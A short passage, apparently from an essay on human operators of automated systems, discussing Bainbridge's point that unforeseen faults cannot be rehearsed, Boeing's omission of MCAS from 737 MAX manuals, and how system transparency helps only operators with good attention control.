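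Rare failures are even harder to train for because, as Bainbridge pointed out, trainers cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. A company may also leave out a fault that its engineers could have foreseen, as Boeing did when it kept MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals. Bainbridge recommended general strategies, which might include comparing independent sensors or returning to a simpler mode of control. These take longer to apply than a rehearsed response, and the officer has only a few minutes.

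Transparency helped people with good attention control but not those without it, and training on the system won't necessarily improve attention control. An easily distracted officer may know exactly what "radar only" means and still overlook it on a crowded screen.
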